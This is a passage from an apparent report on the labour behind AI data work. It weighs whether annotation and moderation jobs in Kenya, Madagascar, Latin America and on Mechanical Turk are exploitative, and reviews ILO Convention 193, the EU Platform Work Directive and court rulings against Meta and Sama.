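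There are some signs of intent. According to GIZ, employers in Kenya have used contracts that end just before workers would qualify for regular benefits, which is hard to explain except as a way to avoid paying those benefits. But this only shows companies taking advantage of workers they already have. Proving that they hired people because they were vulnerable would require something like an internal memo recommending a city because people there cannot afford to refuse, and none of these studies has found one. Impact-sourcing firms do select people because they are poor, but say they do it to help them.

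### Digital colonialism or ordinary service exports

Some researchers see this arrangement as a form of colonialism. They point out that data work often follows old colonial routes, such as from Madagascar to France. The workers receive a wage, while companies in rich countries own the datasets and models and keep the profits. French clients also control the work in Madagascar closely and often give middle-management positions to contractors in North Africa, so Madagascan annotators have little chance of promotion.

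Casilli and colleagues are sympathetic to this view but recognise its limits. Latin America's data workers mainly serve the United States, although most of the region was once under Spanish or Portuguese rule. They call this a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century American policy of keeping European powers out of the region. African workers increasingly serve China too. Modern economic power evidently matters as much as colonial history, and a shared language is enough to explain some of the older routes, without political control.

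The opposing view is that data work is an ordinary service export, like call centres or bookkeeping. A poor country sells what it can produce at a competitive price and earns foreign currency. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* presents online gig work as a possible source of income for countries with too few jobs. In Madagascar, most employees of data companies had better wages and social protection than people in the informal sector. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, counts access to dollars among the benefits for Argentina and writes that there is no evidence of forced labour in data work. However, workers at some outsourcing firms have alleged conditions associated with a risk of forced labour.

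However, Tubaro argues that local employers and families subsidise AI companies abroad. Argentine data workers can accept a few dollars an hour without insurance because their main employer insures them. Many young Madagascans live with their parents because their pay does not cover rent in the capital. The argument is stronger for Madagascar, where data work is often a full-time job. People who earn a little extra in the evening, whether in Paris or Buenos Aires, do not normally expect it to pay for health care.

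The two sides disagree most about the long run. Exporting simple services can help a country develop if workers gain skills, local firms take on more valuable work and the government collects taxes. The countries studied show little sign of this so far. Promotion is rare in Madagascar, and much of the money in Argentina and Egypt arrives through untaxed informal channels. But data work is a young industry, and each of these surveys covers only a few years. Half of the firms still active on the map of Africa have their headquarters on the continent, which suggests that some of the profits may stay there.

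Dependence on foreign clients is a risk in either case. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would dismiss 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November the company was closing down, which it blamed on the lawsuits against it, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. A clothing factory can lose its main buyer just as suddenly, but Meta could take its work elsewhere without moving any machines.

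## Is the work exploitative?

A job can pay badly without being exploitative, as when a village shop pays its only assistant very little because it hardly makes any money itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. A chess player who attacks a weakness in an opponent's defence takes advantage of it, but not unfairly. Anyone who calls data work exploitative therefore has to explain what companies gain from the workers' weak position and why that gain is unfair.

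A person can benefit from a deal and still be exploited. Suppose a hiker is dying of thirst in the desert and a passer-by sells her a bottle of water for $1,000. She is better off than if he had walked on, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price. Defenders of data work tend to compare it with having no such job, while critics compare it with the same job on fair terms.

### What makes an advantage unfair

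Karl Marx thought that employers exploit workers by keeping part of the value the workers produce. People who don't own factories or machines have to sell their labour to someone who does. Suppose an annotator works for eight hours and produces enough value in the first two to cover her wage. Her employer keeps the value she produces in the other six. Marx divided this surplus by the wage to get the rate of exploitation, which here is 6/2, or 300 per cent.

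His calculation relied on the theory that labour determines what goods are worth, which economists largely gave up after the 1870s. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a version that does not need this theory, arguing that workers make the things that have value and owners take some of that value. To apply his version to data work, a critic has to show that workers have little choice but to sell their labour and that buyers gain more from it than they pay. Many ordinary businesses would also meet that test, so it is of little help in deciding whether data work is worse than other jobs.

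Economists such as Joan Robinson used a different test, under which employers exploit workers if they pay them less than their marginal product. The evidence of monopsony power on Mechanical Turk suggests that some requesters did this on a large scale. But by this definition employers can't exploit workers in a perfectly competitive market, however desperate the workers are.

Alan Wertheimer defines a fair price as the one a competitive market would produce if neither side lacked information or faced undue pressure. John Locke had a similar idea in the seventeenth century, when he argued that if anchors usually cost £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000. To show that a requester exploits workers in this sense, a critic needs evidence that informed workers with several buyers to choose from would earn more. Mechanical Turk did not show how long a task would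 take, which is some evidence that they would. But if millions of well-informed people would still accept $2 an hour in a competitive market, that wage is fair by Wertheimer's standard.

Ruth Sample argues that exploiters fail to respect the value of the people they profit from, for example by neglecting their basic needs or taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered. On her account, whether data work is exploitative depends on whether a full-time worker can live on the pay and why the worker has so few options. A requester who buys one label for 8 cents could object that nobody who buys a single apple has to pay enough to feed the seller for a day. But the requester could pay for the time the label takes at a rate that a full-time worker could live on.

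Vrousalis (2019) argues that exploitation is wrong because it makes one person serve another through domination. On his account, a company exploits workers if they accept its terms because of its power over them and it gets richer as a result, even if the terms are fair. Lili, the Indonesian trainer who kept working while in labour because she feared losing the assignment, seems to fit. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller also has power over a hungry customer, yet does nothing wrong by selling a sandwich at a reasonable price.

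Other philosophers look beyond the individual deal. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, argues that obligations of justice arise from the social processes that connect people, even across national borders. Her work is mainly about responsibility, but it suggests a way to think about an industry in which a developer, a vendor, a staffing firm and millions of chatbot users all benefit from cheap labels, though none of them planned the result. A critic would have to show how these arrangements together keep workers' options poor.

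Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. On his view, a wage of $2 an hour is exploitative if the employer can pay so little only because someone has unjustly deprived workers of better jobs, but not if it is low just because workers are plentiful, even if the employer could afford much more. Whether platforms exploited Venezuelans during the collapse of the bolívar would then depend partly on whether the collapse was an injustice or a misfortune.

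### The argument that buyers exploit data workers

Most of these theories can support some version of the following argument, in which "buyers" includes AI developers, platforms and outsourcing firms:

1. Many data workers have poor alternatives.
2. Buyers use this to set terms that they could afford to improve.
3. Those terms are unfair.
4. Using people's poor alternatives to get unfair terms from them is exploitation.
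5. Therefore, these buyers exploit these workers.

The surveys in Venezuela and Egypt leave little doubt that many data workers have poor alternatives. But the argument that the work is exploitative because workers have poor alternatives does not apply to people who can simply stop, such as someone in Louisiana who trains chatbots after work.

Some buyers could afford better terms, and others could not. OpenAI could have raised the pay of Sama's labellers substantially at little extra cost. An outsourcing firm that depends on a single client may be unable to raise pay, in which case the client is the more likely exploiter. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, suggests comparing the profits of companies that use cheap foreign labour with those of similar companies that do not. This would be difficult for AI developers, whose profits depend on much besides labelled data.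 A developer that makes an overall loss may still have gained unfairly from its workers and lost the money elsewhere.

Some improvements would cost buyers very little. A platform could tell workers why it has suspended them, and a client could say what a project is for. Tight budgets don't easily explain why such basic courtesies are missing. A simpler explanation is that workers who need the money will put up with being treated this way.

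Benjamin Ferguson adds the condition that a buyer exploits workers only if it believes, or ought to believe, that its gains wrong them. A requester who makes an honest mistake about how long a task takes would not meet this condition, but some buyers clearly know enough to meet it. In Brookings' *Can crowdsourcing be ethical?*, a researcher who had paid hundreds of poor Americans about $2 an hour for graduate research at Harvard describes the system as exploitative. Microsoft has listed low wages and unpaid labour among the risks in its AI supply chain.

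It is harder to show that low pay alone is unfair. An unequal split of the gains cannot be what makes a price unfair. If a worker who needs $2 an hour to survive produces $10 of value and earns $3, the employer gains $7 and the worker only $1, which looks unfair. But if the hiker in the desert values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 per cent of the gain from buying the water, and she is still the victim. Sample's test works better for the lowest-paid full-time workers, such as the young Madagascans whose wages do not cover rent in the capital.

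Other terms are unfair by almost any standard. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could reject a good answer and still use it. Some Outlier workers say they lost money they had already earned when the platform suspended them. Kenyan employers have reportedly used contracts that end just before workers would qualify for benefits. In these cases, a company withholds what it owes or avoids an obligation, and relies on workers having no better alternative.

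A content moderator who becomes ill from the work may end up worse off than if she had never taken the job. If her employer knew the risk and did little to reduce it, she may be exploited in the more familiar sense, in which one side profits by harming the other.

The argument that crowd work is exploitative therefore holds for some buyers and practices. It is strongest where companies withhold earned pay or expose workers to disturbing material without proper warning or care. It does not show that every low piece rate is exploitative.

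### Consent and mutual benefit

The usual defence of low-paid data work resembles the defence of sweatshops, factories in poor countries with low pay and harsh conditions. Zwolinski argues that when sweatshop workers choose their jobs from a bad set of options, their choice is strong evidence that the job is the best of them. Taking it away would therefore probably harm them. It would also override their decision about how to survive and support a family, which others should respect.

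A person's choice can matter even when they have few options. Zwolinski imagines a kidnapper who asks his prisoner which of two meals she would like and then gives her the other one. He wrongs her further by ignoring her choice, even though she was already captive. By the same reasoning, if campaigners get a labelling office closed because its workers had no better option, they leave those workers with a worse one.

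Zwolinski argues that outsiders should not interfere, but he does not claim that consent makes an employer's conduct admirable or even permissible. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* goes further, arguing that people give valid consent in many standard cases of exploitation and that these cases may therefore not be wrong.

Defenders can also point to pay. Zwolinski cites research that found sweatshop wages were three to seven times the national income in the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Honduras and Nicaragua. Pay for data work is more mixed, as hourly earnings in Egypt and Kenya show.

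*The Condition of the Turking Class* (Horton, 2010) compares online work with migration. Horton cites an estimate that a Nigerian worker's real wage would be 8.4 times as high in the United States. But migrants often have to leave their families and pay American rents, while online workers can reach some of the same buyers from home and choose their own hours. Horton also lists physical safety as an advantage, though he was writing about Mechanical Turk, not about people whose job is to watch violent videos.

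### The Sama trial in Nairobi

The best evidence that data work can improve people's lives comes from a trial at Sama, which hired low-income young people as part of its social mission. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) followed 1,115 applicants to the company's free ten-day course in digital skills. They randomly assigned 548 to take the course and get a referral for a job at Sama, 286 to take the course without a referral, and 281 to get neither. People with a referral still had to pass Sama's interviews.

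About two and a half years later, people in the referral group earned 37 per cent more than the comparison group, whose average was 13,440 Kenyan shillings a month. The earnings gain was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. The referral group's unemployment rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the comparison group's 30 per cent. People in the referral group were also more satisfied with their lives and had 58.8 per cent more savings, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*.

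Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the group's average earnings gain of 37 per cent understates the job's effect on those who got it. If the referral raised earnings only by leading to a job at Sama, the gain for the people it brought into the company was about 74 per cent.

Much of the gain came from working more. The referral group earned 37 per cent more but also worked 22 per cent more hours a week, so its hourly earnings were only about 12 per cent higher (1.37/1.22 ≈ 1.12). That difference still matters for people who had been unemployed.

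The course alone did not produce a significant gain in earnings or employment. After 16 months, people who had taken it without a referral earned somewhat less than the comparison group on one measure. Atkin and colleagues think some were holding out for a technology job. Companies that promote data work as a way to learn skills should therefore not assume that training helps people who don't get a job afterwards.

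One weakness of the trial is that many people in the referral group missed the 16-month survey, although they answered the final one about as often as the comparison group. Another is that Sama's jobs were better than much of the industry's. They paid an average of $301 a month including benefits, which the researchers estimated was about two and a half times the minimum wage, and people stayed for 25 months on average. The researchers describe the work as tagging and annotating images, classifying data and creating datasets, so the results do not show whether moderators or Outlier's contractors benefit.

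The large gain shows that a data job can be far better than the alternatives, as defenders claim, but also how poor those alternatives are, which is the critics' first premise. The trial compared people given a chance at a Sama job with people given none, so it cannot show whether Sama or its clients should have paid more.

### Whether workers think they are treated fairly

In December 2009, Horton randomly assigned 200 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate what share of either Mechanical Turk requesters or employers in their home country treated workers honestly and fairly. Among the 192 usable answers, the average was about 69 per cent for requesters and 64 per cent for employers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But workers asked about requesters were twice as likely to put the share above 80 per cent (44 against 22 per cent).

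Horton concluded that talk of rampant exploitation was mistaken, but his survey cannot establish this because, as he notes, workers' perceptions do not measure actual fairness. He was also a requester asking workers about requesters, and workers whom requesters had treated badly may already have quit.

For *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* (2023), Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues ran two much larger surveys of Americans on the platform. They drew random samples of workers with different levels of experience and received just over 2,000 responses to each survey. On average, workers said that 84.5 per cent of requesters had treated them honestly and fairly, compared with 74.2 per cent of employers elsewhere. Ninety per cent were satisfied with the level of stress, compared with 73 per cent of Americans in their jobs.

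Most of these workers did not depend on the platform. Fifty-six per cent described it as paid leisure, and only 7.5 per cent as full-time work. Even among the full-time workers, almost three-quarters preferred Mechanical Turk to a full-time job in a shop or restaurant at typical pay. Half of all respondents said it would take at least $20 an hour to persuade them to switch to another job, far more than most of them thought anyone could earn on the platform.

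The same workers were less happy with their pay, and 65 per cent said they were underpaid, compared with 43 per cent of Americans in general. The two findings are compatible, because a requester can keep every promise and still offer too little. Moss and colleagues put average pay at $6.85 an hour in late 2019, well above the $2 an hour that Hara and colleagues had found for the median worker. But the $6.85 figure is an average across research studies and leaves out time spent searching for tasks.

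All the authors were affiliated with CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers use Mechanical Turk, so they had an interest in showing that the platform was ethical, but they published their data and questions. Because of a programming mistake, everyone rated requesters before other employers, which could have affected the comparison. The surveys also count each person equally, although a small group of experienced workers does a large share of the tasks. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites a Pew survey in which a quarter of workers got all or most of their income from the site.

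These surveys are a good reason not to describe Americans who took paid surveys on Mechanical Turk as helpless victims. People who know a job well and prefer it to the alternatives deserve to be believed about what it is like. But they may not know what their work is worth to the buyer, and their answers are not evidence about the work of moderators in Nairobi.

### Can hiring someone be worse than not hiring them?

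Suppose one AI company has all its images labelled in Ohio, while another hires people in Nairobi at low wages. The second company makes its workers somewhat better off, while the first does nothing for anyone in Nairobi. Zwolinski asks why critics should blame the second company more than the first.

His question draws on a principle called the non-worseness claim. It holds that if a company has a right not to deal with someone, and the deal benefits both sides, is consensual and harms nobody else, then making the deal cannot be morally worse than not making it. An essay in Noema sets out the resulting puzzle. We cannot consistently believe that the employer wrongs its workers, that it would have done nothing wrong by not hiring them, and that the non-worseness claim is true.

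One way to resolve this is to say that not hiring them is worse than we thought. Perhaps rich companies have a duty to help poor people, and the company in Ohio is neglecting it. The company in Nairobi would then look better, but only by comparison.

Critics of sweatshops more often reject the non-worseness claim. Zwolinski himself recounts a court case about a tugboat whose master demanded £1,000 for throwing a rope to a ship in distress. The ship's master agreed, but later sued and got £800 back. Both sides gained from the rescue, so the case shows that a mutually beneficial deal can still be exploitative. It does not fully refute Zwolinski's argument, because the tug's master arguably had a duty to help, while no AI company has a duty to hire people in Nairobi.

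A better reply is that people can acquire duties by choosing to deal with someone. Nobody has to hire a waiter, for example, but in many countries anyone who does has to pay the minimum wage. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) argues that sweatshop owners owe their workers a non-exploitative wage even though they did not have to hire them. Landstrom argues that people who benefit from structural injustice have a duty not to present its victims with choices that keep the injustice going.

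The comparison with not hiring also leaves out the option of hiring the same people on better terms. If a company that needs images labelled could easily pay more, and would have gone ahead at the higher price, the workers' alternative was a better-paid job. In that case, the fact that unemployment would have been worse does not justify the low wage.

Data work does not always meet the non-worseness claim's conditions of consent and benefit. A moderator who did not know what she would see has not properly consented, and one who becomes ill may not have benefited. Zwolinski's defence is most convincing for a buyer who tells workers the truth, pays for everything they finish and could not pay more without giving up the project.

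Even then, people can disagree about what to do. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that we should sometimes allow a wrong in order to do more good. Someone who accepts this can blame an employer for its low wages and still oppose a boycott that would put its workers out of work.

### A well-paid trainer and a secure labeller

The theories differ most clearly on jobs that are good in one way and bad in another. In one invented case, a doctor with a hospital job earns $85 an hour in the evenings correcting a chatbot's medical answers, but the company can drop her at any time without giving a reason. In another, a labeller in Nairobi earns $1.30 an hour outlining cars, but has a permanent contract with fixed hours, sick pay and a right to notice.

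| Theory | Does the company exploit the doctor? | Does the company exploit the labeller? |
|---|---|---|
| Marx | It may profit from her work, but she does not have to work for it | Yes, if he has to sell his labour and the company keeps a surplus |
| Wertheimer | No, if other companies compete for doctors | Yes, if he would earn more in a competitive market |
| Sample | Probably not, since she can easily meet her needs | Yes, if full-time pay does not cover his basic needs |
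| Vrousalis | Probably not, since she can afford to refuse its terms | Probably, if he accepts low pay because he cannot afford to leave |
| Structural theories | Probably not | Yes, if unjust conditions have left him with few options |

The doctor's contract is insecure, but this gives the company little power over her while she has the hospital job. If she gave up that job and came to depend on the company, the company could threaten to drop her unless she accepted unpaid training or a lower rate. Vrousalis could then call the arrangement exploitative even at $85 an hour.

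The labeller's contract protects him from sudden dismissal but does not make his wage fair. If the outsourcing firm that employs him barely breaks even because a large client has forced down the firm's price, most of the blame for an unfair wage belongs to the client.

### Whether hiding the workers is a separate wrong

A company can hide its workers without exploiting them. Politicians often use ghostwriters, who may earn good money and agree to stay anonymous. If the allegations against Nate are true, it would have misled its investors even if it had paid its contractors in the Philippines $50 an hour. A platform that openly advertises human labour at 50 cents an hour may well exploit its workers, though it deceives no one about them.

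Hiding workers from customers can harm the workers because companies then face fewer questions about working conditions. Companies that benefit from this lack of scrutiny have another reason to keep their products looking automatic. The lack of scrutiny helps exploitation continue, but it isn't what makes a wage unfair.

Hiding the nature of the work from the workers themselves is more closely connected to exploitation. Consent is central to Zwolinski's defence, and people can't give meaningful consent to a job if the company hides what it involves. He accepts that ignorance can make workers' choices less voluntary, and suggests stronger disclosure rules as one remedy. Wertheimer's fair price also assumes that neither side has been denied relevant information.

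A client can keep its name and products secret and still tell workers that they will see violence or that their videos will train a surveillance system. Workers then know what they are agreeing to and can refuse the job if they object.

### Whether higher pay would cost jobs

Zwolinski and other defenders of sweatshops warn that better pay could leave workers without jobs. The risk is smaller where buyers of labour have monopsony power. That power probably varies between platforms, outsourcing firms and expert work.

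Under OpenAI's contract with Sama, another dollar an hour would have raised a labeller's take-home pay from $1.32 to $2.32, ignoring tax. The labellers as a group would have earned less only if the higher price had eliminated more than 43 per cent of their working hours (1 − 1.32/2.32 ≈ 0.43). OpenAI probably would not have cut its order that much because of an 8 per cent price rise. But the gain to the group would not have helped those who lost their jobs, and the Sama trial suggests they would have lost a lot.

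A client could also move the work to a cheaper country, as platforms have done with moderation. Automation is a greater risk in data work than in sewing shirts, because the buyers are experts in it. In the earlier break-even example, raising pay from $0.20 to $0.25 per case would reduce the number of cases needed to justify automation from 20 million to about 13.3 million. A client with 15 million cases would then have a reason to automate, provided the software works.

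Better treatment that costs buyers little, such as clear reasons for a rejection, carries much less of this risk, as does reducing workers' need to accept bad terms. The philosopher Allen Wood points out that governments can fight exploitation by giving vulnerable people resources instead of banning the deals they make. A moderator with an adequate income to fall back on could refuse to watch violent videos for eight hours a day, and her employer would have to offer better terms.

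## What have unions, courts and governments changed?

Governments agreed on the first international treaty about platform work in June 2026, and European Union (EU) countries had until 2 December to pass similar rules. Neither has changed much yet for people who label data. The measurable gains so far have come mostly from lawsuits and pay campaigns, and have gone mainly to content moderators and to workers in the United States.

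### The ILO's treaty on platform work

The ILO is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (Convention 193) by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Delegates cast these votes, and each member state sends two for its government, one for its employers and one for its workers. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* lists the United States and New Zealand among the governments that voted against, and Britain and India among those that abstained. The American delegate objected to binding, prescriptive rules for a fast-changing part of the economy.

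Article 1 covers platforms that use automated systems to organise or facilitate paid work, whether online or in a particular place. It includes the self-employed as well as employees. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for strong rules during the drafting, counts data labelling and content moderation among the online work that the treaty covers. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, explains in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) that a website that only carries job adverts would fall outside the treaty.

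Under Article 9 of ILO Convention No. 193, governments must ensure that platform workers are classified correctly, "guided mainly by the facts" of the work and the payment. A court should therefore give more weight to a platform's control over the work than to what the contract calls the worker. The ILO points out in *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform* that the Convention does not by itself make anyone an employee.

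People on the workers' side disagree about how useful Article 9 is. An earlier draft said "primarily" instead of "mainly", and the final text adds "among other elements". Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, by an adviser to an Indian federation of drivers and delivery riders, calls this a loss, because platforms could use those other elements to deny that their workers are employees. De Stefano thinks the same words allow governments to presume employment where the evidence points that way. National courts and parliaments will have to settle the question. The ILO had already recommended in 2006 that facts should decide who is an employee, so the main advance is that countries that ratify the Convention would have to follow that principle.

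The treaty gives employees more than it gives the self-employed, especially on pay:

| Subject | Employee of a platform | Self-employed platform worker |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage (Article 10) | Required, if the country has one | Governments only have to consider it |
| Pay in full and on time (Article 10) | Required | Required |
| Work expenses (Article 10) | Compensation according to national law | No explicit right |
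| Social security (Article 12) | Same terms as other employees | Same terms as other self-employed people, which may mean very little |
| Explanation of automated decisions (Article 15) | On request | On request, though governments may adapt the rule |
| Unlawful suspension (Article 17) | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The invented worker labelled 60 images at $0.08 each, had three rejected and spent 20 minutes looking for tasks. If she is self-employed, Article 10 protects the $4.56 she earned for the 57 accepted images. It does not cover the 20 minutes, and it covers the rejected images only if her contract or national law entitles her to payment for them.

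Subasinghe, the legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, writes that unpaid time can make up 40 per cent of platform workers' effective working time. Subasinghe argues that older ILO conventions already entitle employees to pay for hours at the employer's disposal, which could include waiting for tasks. A self-employed labeller would benefit only if a court reclassified her as an employee or her government extended the rule to self-employed workers. Subasinghe writes that Australia, France, New York City and British Columbia have extended pay protections to some self-employed platform workers.

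Article 15 covers sudden suspensions like Lili's. A worker can ask for a written explanation if an automated system makes a significant decision that harms her access to work. She can also ask for a review if the system withholds money, suspends her account or ends her engagement. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano argues that this means a person must be able to reverse the decision, because software that applies the same rules to the same data would not really be reviewing anything. Labour Review criticises negotiators for replacing a requirement for human review with a vaguer phrase.

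Employers fought hard over these rules. One objection, according to MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, was that the ILO has a mandate to regulate labour, not technology. The three write for an American law firm that represents employers. Employers won a clause in Article 24 that requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A platform could cite the clause to keep its rating criteria secret, although De Stefano argues that it cannot justify withholding what workers need to know. A platform might also have an employee click to confirm each suspension, then argue that no automated system made the decision.

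The Convention also covers occupational disease, and Article 5 lets workers leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano applies this to online workers who see harmful content. The right to leave fits a delivery rider in a storm better than a moderator, who may become ill after watching thousands of videos even if no single video poses an imminent danger.

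### Exclusions and ratification

Governments can exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if covering them would raise substantial problems. They must first consult employers and unions, give the ILO their reasons and, where practicable, extend the rules to the excluded groups later. A government could try to exclude online labellers by arguing that their platforms are abroad and hard to inspect.

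Negotiators also ran out of time for a Recommendation, a non-binding companion text with detailed guidance. Labour Review expects them to return to it in two or three years. *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion* (Hiriyur, 2026) criticises the Convention for overlooking how disadvantages combine for marginalised workers, though Article 20 requires governments to protect migrants and refugees from abuse.

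The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect 12 months after the first two ratifications. In December 2026 it bound no government, and it could not have taken effect before June 2027 even if two countries had ratified it on the day of the vote. Unions in Mauritius met their labour minister in September to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. MacDonald and colleagues expect dozens of countries to ratify, but not the United States, where many of the largest data companies are based.

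### A suspended labeller in Kenya

Suppose Kenya ratifies the Convention, and a US platform then suspends a self-employed labeller in Nairobi and keeps the $25 in her account. The Convention covers her because it includes online work and the self-employed. Article 24 requires Kenya to apply it to people who work in its territory and to platforms that operate there. A company with no Kenyan office might argue that it does not operate in Kenya, since the Convention does not define "operate".

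If software suspended her, she should be able to get a written explanation and a review. If she finished the work and the platform accepted it, she should also get the $25. She would not get the minimum wage unless a court found that she was an employee or Kenya extended it to the self-employed.

She may still need a new Kenyan law before she can sue. Kenya's constitution makes ratified treaties part of national law, but most articles of the Convention require governments to take "appropriate measures" and let them decide what platforms must do. If a local agency had recruited her, Kenya would also have to decide which duties fall on the agency and which on the platform, so that they could not blame each other.

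A platform worker's contract may say that American law applies. Under Article 19, the law of the country where she works should "preferably" govern her terms, but "contractual arrangements" are also taken into account. Labour Review says platforms will use this as a loophole. De Stefano replies that Article 21 promises workers easy access to a remedy, so a clause that forces someone to pursue a small claim abroad should not count. Kenya could avoid the dispute by making its own rules mandatory for all platform work done in the country.

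The EU agency Eurofound (2026) is too optimistic for this case when it summarises the Convention as meaning that platforms cannot get around it by operating across borders. Even if she won in Nairobi, she might have to enforce the judgment in the United States, which would cost far more than $25. A union or regulator would have a better chance if it took on thousands of such claims together, or if it could threaten the platform's business in Kenya.

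### Staff in an outsourcing office

The Convention probably does not cover most office staff at outsourcing firms, including many of the moderators whose injuries drew attention to data work. An ordinary employer with supervisors and shifts is not a digital labour platform, even if it uses software to measure its staff. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* describes how two people may face much the same automated control, but only the one who works through a platform gets the Convention's safeguards.

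The Convention might cover some outsourced workers, because its definition of an intermediary includes a company in a subcontracting chain between a platform and a worker. If a firm in Nairobi supplies staff to a labelling platform whose software assigns their tasks, the firm could count as an intermediary and its staff as platform workers. A lawyer might also argue that a social media company counts as a platform under the Convention when its software sends posts to a contractor's moderators, but nobody has tested that argument, and the definition was written for people like couriers and crowd workers.

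Office staff usually have employment contracts, so ordinary labour law already gives them a minimum wage and protection against unfair dismissal, at least on paper. The main right they lack under the Convention is the right to an explanation when software marks them down. The Convention also doesn't help them hold the client responsible, which the Kenyan moderators have had to try to do in court.

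### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU went further than the ILO on employment status. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, creates a rebuttable presumption of employment. If a worker points to facts that show the platform directs and controls her work, such as fixed prices, time limits and screen monitoring, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Without the presumption, a worker often has to prove her case with data that only the platform holds.

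Earlier drafts would have applied the presumption only if the work met a set number of criteria. After months of dispute, negotiators replaced the criteria with a general reference to facts that indicate control and direction under national law (Eunews, 2024). France opposed even this version in an early vote. The change leaves more for each country to decide, but Social Europe's *Platform work directive delivering rights for all* argues that governments are not allowed to bring the criteria back, because the presumption is supposed to make reclassification easier. On the employers' side, Parekh and Bell warn in *EU Platform Work Directive* that some countries may find the presumption and the limits on automated management difficult to introduce.

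The directive also gives workers a right to human review of significant automated decisions, which is clearer than the ILO's "human involvement". Platforms must tell workers about the systems that monitor them, and must not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

Only four of the 27 EU member states implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports from the same count that the four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few had laws that already met part of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker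 Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted three countries, not including Lithuania. Countries that missed the deadline risk fines, and unions warn that some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

The delay matters because a directive generally gives workers no rights against a private company until their country passes a law to implement it. The GDPR applies directly, so noyb could file its complaints against Scale AI without waiting for national legislation. An Outlier worker in Berlin cannot yet rely on the new presumption, though German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

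Germany had not produced a draft bill by early November. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses another problem there, food delivery platforms' use of subcontractors. If a courier is already a subcontractor's employee, a presumption of employment does not by itself make the platform responsible for her. The same problem arises when data companies hire through staffing firms. The directive requires equal protection for people who work through intermediaries, but lets national governments decide how to provide it.

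The directive does not directly protect workers outside the EU. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), it applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and platforms must declare the work in the country where people do it. A French woman who trains chatbots for an American company can therefore benefit, while a Kenyan who labels images for a German carmaker cannot. A platform could extend its European terms to everyone because one system is simpler to run. It could also send fewer tasks to Europeans, at least where the client doesn't need a native speaker.

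### What courts have decided

In the clearest ruling on crowd work, Germany's Federal Labour Court found in December 2020 that a man who did small jobs through an app was an employee. He mostly photographed product displays in shops and petrol stations. His contract did not oblige him to accept any job, but the platform's rating system rewarded people who kept working, and he did almost 3,000 jobs in 11 months. The ruling shows that ratings can control a worker as effectively as a supervisor's orders, though a court could decide differently about someone who labels images for an hour a week.

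In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona ruled that the mental illness of a moderator who worked for a Meta contractor was a work accident. Under Spanish law, a work accident entitles a worker to higher sick pay than an ordinary illness does. The case concerned only one moderator, but the court accepted that the job had caused the illness, which Meta's critics have had trouble proving elsewhere.

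The Kenyan cases go further because they also target the client, Meta. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over pay and conditions, and alleged that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. In March 2023, after Sama stopped doing moderation, other moderators sued over the loss of their jobs. This group, which grew to 185 people, also alleged that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, had refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama.

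Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 a judge disagreed. For the purposes of temporary orders, including the one for psychological care, he treated Meta as the principal employer because it supplied the digital workspace and set the performance standards. Settlement talks failed that autumn, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals and let both cases proceed.

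These rulings mean that Kenyan courts can hear claims against a client over how its contractor treated people in Kenya. They don't establish that Meta or Sama broke the law. When the Court of Appeal ruled, no court had yet decided whether the dismissals were unlawful, whether moderation had made the claimants ill or whether anyone owed them compensation.

Sama's liquidation makes the rulings about Meta more important, because a company that is closing down may have little money for claimants even if they win. Koebler notes that workers have repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and PTSD, and Sama blames lawsuits for its closure. But losing its Meta contract would have badly hurt the firm even without the lawsuits. Employers can reasonably argue that litigation makes clients wary of a country, and moderators can reasonably argue that a client should not be able to avoid responsibility by leaving.

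### Settlements and open claims in the United States

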